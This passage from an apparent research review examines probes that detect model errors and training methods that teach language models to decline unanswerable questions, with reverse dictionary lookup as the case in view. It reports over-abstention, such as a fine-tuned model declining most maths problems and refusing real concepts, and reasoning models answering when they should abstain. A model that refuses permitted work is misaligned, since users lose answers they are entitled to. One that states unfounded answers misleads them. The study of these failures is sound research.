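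A probe should also be compared with a baseline that uses only the model's output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to such a baseline for a Qwen model raised the AUC on multiple-choice questions from about 0.82 to 0.85. On single true or false statements, a better probe raised the AUC of hidden states alone from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain from adding the probe to the output baseline grew only from 0.002 to 0.004. The better probe mostly improved at finding errors that the output already revealed.

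*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports an even less favourable result for probes when models write their own answers. Ten simple features of the answer's text predicted correctness at least as well as hidden-state probes. Rough automatic rules for marking answers as correct also created false signals, which persisted when the researchers tested the probes on other data.

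The same study includes a task built to rule out such shortcuts. An ant moves around a grid, and the model has to judge a statement about where it ends up. The false statements use positions that are correct for other paths, so the statement alone doesn't reveal whether it is true. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's output 0.59. On long paths, which the model could not follow, they scored 0.58 and 0.54. This is good evidence that a model can hold information its output doesn't show, but only where it has partly worked out the answer.

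The choice of baseline also matters when interpreting *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026). In five models, the paper averaged the difference between hidden states for right and wrong answers, then scored new answers along the resulting direction. It compared this score with the probability the model gives to the answer's text. On science questions, the AUC in a small Qwen model was 0.69 for the direction and 0.58 for the probability. The largest gains in choosing the right answer, 38 to 52 percentage points, came on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where choosing by probability was right only 29% to 40% of the time. Beating such a weak baseline doesn't show that the direction would beat a better output-based signal, such as self-rated truth.

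The direction did not help when models wrote their own answers, a task closer to reverse lookup than choosing from a list is. Each model answer to a trivia question came with four alternatives. Using the direction to choose among the five gave 35.3% correct, compared with 36.0% for the model's first answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one among the five would have given 46.7%.

Probes often fail when the task changes. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Know More Than They Show* that probes for errors generalise only to tasks that need similar skills. Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction learned from science questions did 11 to 27 percentage points worse than answer probability at choosing how a sentence should continue. Servedio et al. (2025) add that many earlier studies of truthfulness relied on artificial statements, which are a poor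 guide to the text that models write. A probe trained on trivia or on questions about invented names would therefore need new tests before use on descriptions.

Some kinds of error are also harder to detect than others. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, rather than whether the result is true. False answers that draw on learned associations have hidden states much like those of true answers. False answers without such associations form a distinct group that is easier to detect. Answering *isolationism* to the description of *unilateralism* seems to be the first kind of error, so a probe might miss it even if it could detect an invented word like *irkstom*.

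Finally, the information a probe reads may play a different role in the model than its designer assumes. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examined models that mention several possible answers while reasoning. On one task, a probe trained on the positions just before these mentions predicted the next candidate far more accurately than the final answer. On another task, with a different model, the final answer was easier to predict. In a reverse lookup, a probe that seems to detect a missing term might only detect that the model is about to write "I don't know".

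### How to test for a missing term

None of these studies trained a probe to separate descriptions that have a term from descriptions that don't. Researchers could use lexical gaps to do this, by describing a concept that has a word in Korean but not in English and asking a bilingual model for the word in each language. They would do the same for concepts that have a word only in English.

| Concept described | Request for an English word | Request for a Korean word |
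|---|---|---|
| Has a word only in Korean | No term | Term exists |
| Has a word only in English | Term exists | No term |

Each description appears once where a term exists and once where none does, so its length, topic or difficulty cannot predict whether a term exists. With equal numbers of the two kinds of concept, the requested language alone cannot predict this either. A probe could succeed only if the hidden state combined information about the description and the requested language.

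The probe could still learn the shortcut of predicting that a term exists whenever a request for a Korean word involves a concept typical of Korean culture. To rule this out, the test should include concepts that have a word in both languages and concepts that have one in neither. Researchers should also train the probe on one area, such as emotions, and test it on another, such as kinship, with no concept appearing in both sets.

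Jung and colleagues' lists are too short for this test. Using 19 gap words from each language would give 38 requests with a term and 38 without. Even if all the requests were independent, a measured AUC of 0.70 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.58 to 0.82. With 300 requests of each kind, the interval would be about 0.66 to 0.74.

Researchers should next compare concepts that have no term with terms the model knows but fails to name. To find such naming failures, they could collect words that a model fails to produce in 21 attempts but produces when given the first letter. If a probe separated missing terms from easily named words with an AUC of 0.85, but from these naming failures with an AUC of only 0.52, it would be detecting difficulty retrieving a word. That would justify the answer "I cannot name it" but not "there is no such term".

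The prompt should name the requested language before giving the description, so that researchers can train a probe on the hidden state at the description's last token, before the model starts its reply. Researchers should also report results separately for requests where the model went on to offer a word, because otherwise the probe might only be predicting the model's own abstentions. The probe would be worth using only if it predicted better than the similarity of the nearest dictionary word, the disagreement among sampled answers, and a probe trained on another model's hidden states.

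An intervention could then test whether the model uses this information. Researchers could take the model's average internal state for requests where no term exists, subtract the average for requests where one does, and add the difference to the model's state as it answers new requests. If "there is no such term" became more common for real gaps but not for naming failures, the model would be using a signal about the vocabulary. If it became equally common for both, the intervention would only have made the model more reluctant to answer.

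## Training models to decline

A model can carry a signal that its answer will be wrong and still give the answer. Further training can make it act on the signal, but it can also make the model decline more often without improving its choice of when to decline. Many common scores improve in both cases. The experiments so far use factual questions, invented concepts or problems with missing information, so their relevance to reverse lookup depends on whether the training transfers to that task.

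### Relabelling the questions a model fails

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples of the replies it should give. R-Tuning, a well-known version from 2024, starts by finding questions that the model gets wrong. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a strict form of R-Tuning as a baseline in *TruthRL*. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know". They kept the correct answers to the other questions and trained the model to reproduce both kinds of reply.

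In reverse lookup, this procedure would give the same label to a description of *unilateralism* that the model cannot match to the word and to a description that no word fits. It could therefore teach the model to say "I cannot name it" but not "there is no such term". The labels also go out of date, because they record what the model could do before training changed it.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) changed the ordinary training answers instead. Fine-tuning often makes a model imitate answers that contain facts it doesn't know, which may teach it to guess. The researchers split each answer into claims and asked the original model five questions about each factual claim. Another model then removed the claims that the original model could not recall consistently, and wrote a refusal if too little remained.

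One comparison with Qwen3 4B kept the number of refusals in the training data at 302 and varied only which factual claims stayed in the other answers. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model refused 214 times after training on answers with only facts it knew, and 4 times after training on answers with only facts it didn't know. The training answers with unknown facts were also somewhat shorter, but the difference in refusals is large. A few hundred examples of declining may do little if the rest of the training data teaches the model to state facts it doesn't know.

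### Scoring right, wrong and missing answers

Reinforcement learning needs no "I don't know" labels. The model generates several replies to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes the better replies more likely. Wei and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Their algorithm, GRPO, compares each reply's reward r with the average for its group and divides by the group's standard deviation s:

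advantage = (r − average)/s.

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. If a group of eight has one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions, the average reward is −3/8, so the abstentions have a positive advantage, though a smaller one than the right answer has. With four right answers, one wrong one and three abstentions, the average is 3/8 and the abstentions become less likely. Abstentions therefore become more likely whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which agrees with the 50% threshold that *TIAR* (2026) derives for this reward.

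A larger penalty raises the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. A binary reward gives −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers. Wei and colleagues found that it quickly reduced abstention almost to zero.

Rewarding abstention can also stop a model from learning answers it could have found. *KARL* (2026) reports that, early in training, most of the groups of replies that influence abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions. The model can then learn to decline before it has explored enough to find the right answers. This would especially affect words the model rarely retrieves. If it produces a word in 5% of attempts, about two-thirds of its groups of eight replies will not contain the word (0.95⁸). In any of those groups that includes an abstention, abstaining will be the best reply.

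Wei and colleagues trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, then tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives averages over the four sets when the models had no search results to read.

| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Llama, R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
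| Llama, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Llama, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompt only | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| Qwen, R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 46% |
| Qwen, binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
| Qwen, three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |

The three-way reward cut Llama's wrong answers by more than half and lowered its share of right answers by only about 1 percentage point. R-Tuning led to a similar number of abstentions but lowered the share of right answers by 12 points.

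Over-abstention can also spread to tasks outside the training data. On a set of school maths problems, a model solved 83.0% before training. After R-Tuning on factual questions, it declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%. After training with the three-way reward, it declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

The order of training may matter too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that models lost much of their ability to answer factual questions when they were taught to refuse harmful requests before they were taught to decline unknown questions. Training in the reverse order preserved that ability.

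### Rewarding accurate confidence

A third method has the model give an answer along with its confidence q that the answer is right. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a simple reward is

reward = y − (q − y)².

If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence q equals p. The model therefore gains by stating the true probability and by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence.

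*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes SaySelf, a method that first trains a model on written reflections about its uncertainty, then uses reinforcement learning to improve its stated confidence. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) cites a simpler approach, in which the model adds "sure" or "unsure" after its answer.

When a model states its confidence, each user or surrounding system can set its own threshold. For reverse lookup, the model would also need to state the probability that a term exists for the description, and training would have to score that probability against an answer key.

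### Declining more often without choosing better

Wei and colleagues' main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. R-Tuning raised Llama's average score from −20.9 to −13.6, but the share of its answers that were right hardly changed. Randomly withholding the original model's answers until it answered as few questions as the R-Tuned model would have left 20.1% right and 33.3% wrong, for a score of about −13. On average, the extra abstentions were therefore no better than random ones. In Qwen, however, R-Tuning did raise the share of answers that were right.

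A much smaller intervention had a similar effect. Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, added one new token to Llama 3.1 8B and trained only its vector, using 20 paragraphs defining hallucinations. They then told the model not to generate whatever the token stood for. On 1,000 factual questions, abstentions rose from 46.2% to 60.5%. Wrong answers fell from 28.7% to 21.9%, but right answers fell slightly more, from 25.1% to 17.6%. Among the questions the model answered, the share it got right therefore slipped from 46.7% to 44.6%. Simply telling the model "Do not generate hallucinations" gave nearly the same share of right answers, with even more abstentions.

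To separate better choices from more frequent abstention, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compared methods at the same coverage, the share of questions a model answers. If r₀ is the original error rate and c is the coverage, the error rate among the answers given is

r = r₀/c − G − D(1 − c)/c.

Here D is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. G is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, all divided by the number of questions the model still answers.

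In a hypothetical case, a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions wrong, then withholds 300 of its answers. If it chooses those 300 at random, about 150 of them would have been wrong. Its errors fall to about 350, but about half of the 700 answers it still gives are wrong. If 84% of the withheld answers would have been wrong, 248 errors remain, or 35% of the answers it gives. Correcting 50 of those errors would lower the rate to 28%.

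Zhang and colleagues applied this to Wei and colleagues' three-way reward, using three models and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of the answers withheld after training would have been wrong before training. They then used semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers disagree in meaning, to decide which of the untrained model's answers to withhold. This did just as well, at 84.6%. The trained models still made fewer errors because they also answered better, with G averaging 5.1 percentage points.

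Wei and colleagues had credited the gains to the model better recognizing what it knows. The comparison qualifies that explanation but doesn't rule it out. Choosing by the untrained model's token probabilities achieved only 59.5%. Semantic entropy requires several samples for each question, whereas training seems to let a model choose about as well in a single reply.

R-Tuning did worse in the same comparison, with 29.0% of its answers wrong, against 23.6% for the untrained models with semantic entropy at the same coverage. Zhang and colleagues also trained models only to answer accurately, then used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. These models' error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points below that of models trained with the three-way reward. The advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, while the other two models did slightly worse than with the three-way reward.

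A system that uses a separate signal to decide when to withhold answers can adjust its threshold after training. Changing the abstention reward is a less dependable way to control how often a model abstains. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward from −0.5 to 0.5, abstentions on CRAG rose from 15.4% to 33.7% when the model could read search results. But when Zhang and colleagues tried the same rewards on other questions, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings.

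### Reasoning training can weaken abstention

Developers train reasoning models mainly on problems whose answers a program can check. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this training affects abstention, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, questions about unknown facts and maths problems with missing information. On average, two reasoning models abstained on 24% fewer of these questions than the ordinary models they were built from. They did worse even on maths and science, the main subjects of their training.

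A longer reasoning budget generally made one of these models more accurate but no better, and sometimes worse, at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the versions of the model Tülu 3 that its developers released after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the last stage, which used reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The researchers suggest that rewarding definite answers makes models too willing to give them, which fits the earlier argument about incentives.

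Newer studies support the finding with more models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. The reasoning versions were much weaker at abstaining relative to answering. They identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 also abstained less at higher reasoning settings when given robot instructions it should not have followed as given.

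The damage seems reversible. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded models for correct replies and penalised them for continuing to reason after they had established whether information was missing. Across four small models, abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models kept their ability to answer.

Li and Gu (2026) needed only one training question in *AbstentionOPSD*. It asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call when the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but does not give the initial rate. They instructed one copy of a Qwen3 reasoning model to answer if possible and otherwise abstain. A second copy, without the instruction, generated 32 replies. Training then moved the second copy's token probabilities towards those of the instructed copy, and they repeated this step ten times.

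On a test of 744 questions, training raised the share of unanswerable ones that the 4-billion-parameter model handled correctly from 47.0% to 86.1%. With the instruction alone, the share was 74.8%. The trained model wrongly declined 3.2% of answerable questions, up from none, and its accuracy on them fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. When Li and Gu restored the missing rate in the training question, the improvement disappeared. Probes showed that training did not change the model's internal information about missing premises, so the model apparently learned to act on a signal it already had.

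A careful reader can see that the payphone problem lacks a rate, but nothing in a description shows that no word fits it, so the same training might have no signal to use. In reverse lookup, reasoning also helps models recover words they know but fail to name, a benefit these tests don't measure. A fair test would count both the existing words that reasoning recovers and the false answers it produces when no word exists.

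### Would training on invented names transfer?

No published experiment seems to have trained a model to decline questions about invented names and then tested it on descriptions with no term. Cheang and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They tested whether learning to decline questions where the model's errors draw on learned associations transfers to questions where they don't, and vice versa. To tell the two kinds of error apart, they blocked the flow of information from the name in each question to the position where Llama-3-8B would answer. They called a wrong answer associated if this changed the output a lot, and unassociated if it didn't.

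They then trained the model to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, while keeping its replies to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. It refused 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

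Questions about invented names probably resemble the unassociated errors, because the model has learned nothing about the name. Answering *isolationism* instead of *unilateralism* seems closer to an associated error. If the same pattern holds for words, training on invented names would help least when a familiar word nearly fits, which is when a wrong answer is most convincing.

The training might also make models reject real words. Becker and colleagues tested their method on equal numbers of questions about real and invented concepts. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised the refusal rate for invented concepts from 43.9% to 66.3%, but the share of refusals that concerned invented concepts fell from 79.0% to 71.4%. This implies that the refusal rate for real concepts rose from about 12% to 27%.

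These figures fit a model that merely became more cautious. If the signal behind its refusals follows a normal distribution with the same spread for real and invented concepts, both pairs of rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.77. The results don't show how many of the rejected concepts were rare, or how often the model denied that they existed. But in PhantomBench, models declined rare terms in much the same way as invented ones, which suggests that added caution would affect rare terms most.

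Even a small change in the prompt can undo this kind of training. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to answer "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the researchers removed this instruction from the test prompts, the model no longer declined any unanswerable questions. Moving from invented names to descriptions is a much larger change, so the training may not carry over.

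### A training set with rare and missing words

A training set for reverse lookup should include rare words that the model can name, so that it doesn't learn to decline just because a word is rare. The set should also have different replies for words the model cannot name and words that do not exist.

| Description | How to choose it | Reply to train |
|---|---|---|
| Common word | The model names it reliably | The word |
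| Rare word the model can name | The model names it reliably | The word |
| Rare word the model cannot name | A dictionary lists it, but repeated attempts fail | "I cannot name it" |
| No word | A large group that includes specialists finds none | "There is no such term" |

The four groups should match in topic, length and style of description. Variety also matters. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that training a model to refuse several kinds of question about people had more effect when each kind was asked about different people.

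Researchers could train four copies of one model, all of which would practise naming words from descriptions. The first would do nothing else. The second would also learn to decline questions about invented names, and the third would use the full set in the table. The fourth would use the same descriptions as the third, but with the abstentions assigned at random, to show how much the scores improve from declining more often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) includes a similar control, which replaces a random 30% of training answers with "I don't know".

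The test should use areas of vocabulary that none of the copies saw in training, and compare the copies at the same coverage. Training on invented names would have transferred usefully if the second copy said "there is no such term" more often than the first when no word existed, but no more often about rare words. If the copies were tested on separate words, detecting a rise in false denials of rare words from 5% to 10% would take about 430 rare words per copy.

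The share of training descriptions that have no matching word also matters. About 60% of Tsvilodub and colleagues' training questions were unanswerable. A model trained on a similar mix of descriptions could greatly overestimate how often users describe a word that doesn't exist. Researchers should therefore also report results on a test where only about one description in twenty has no matching word.
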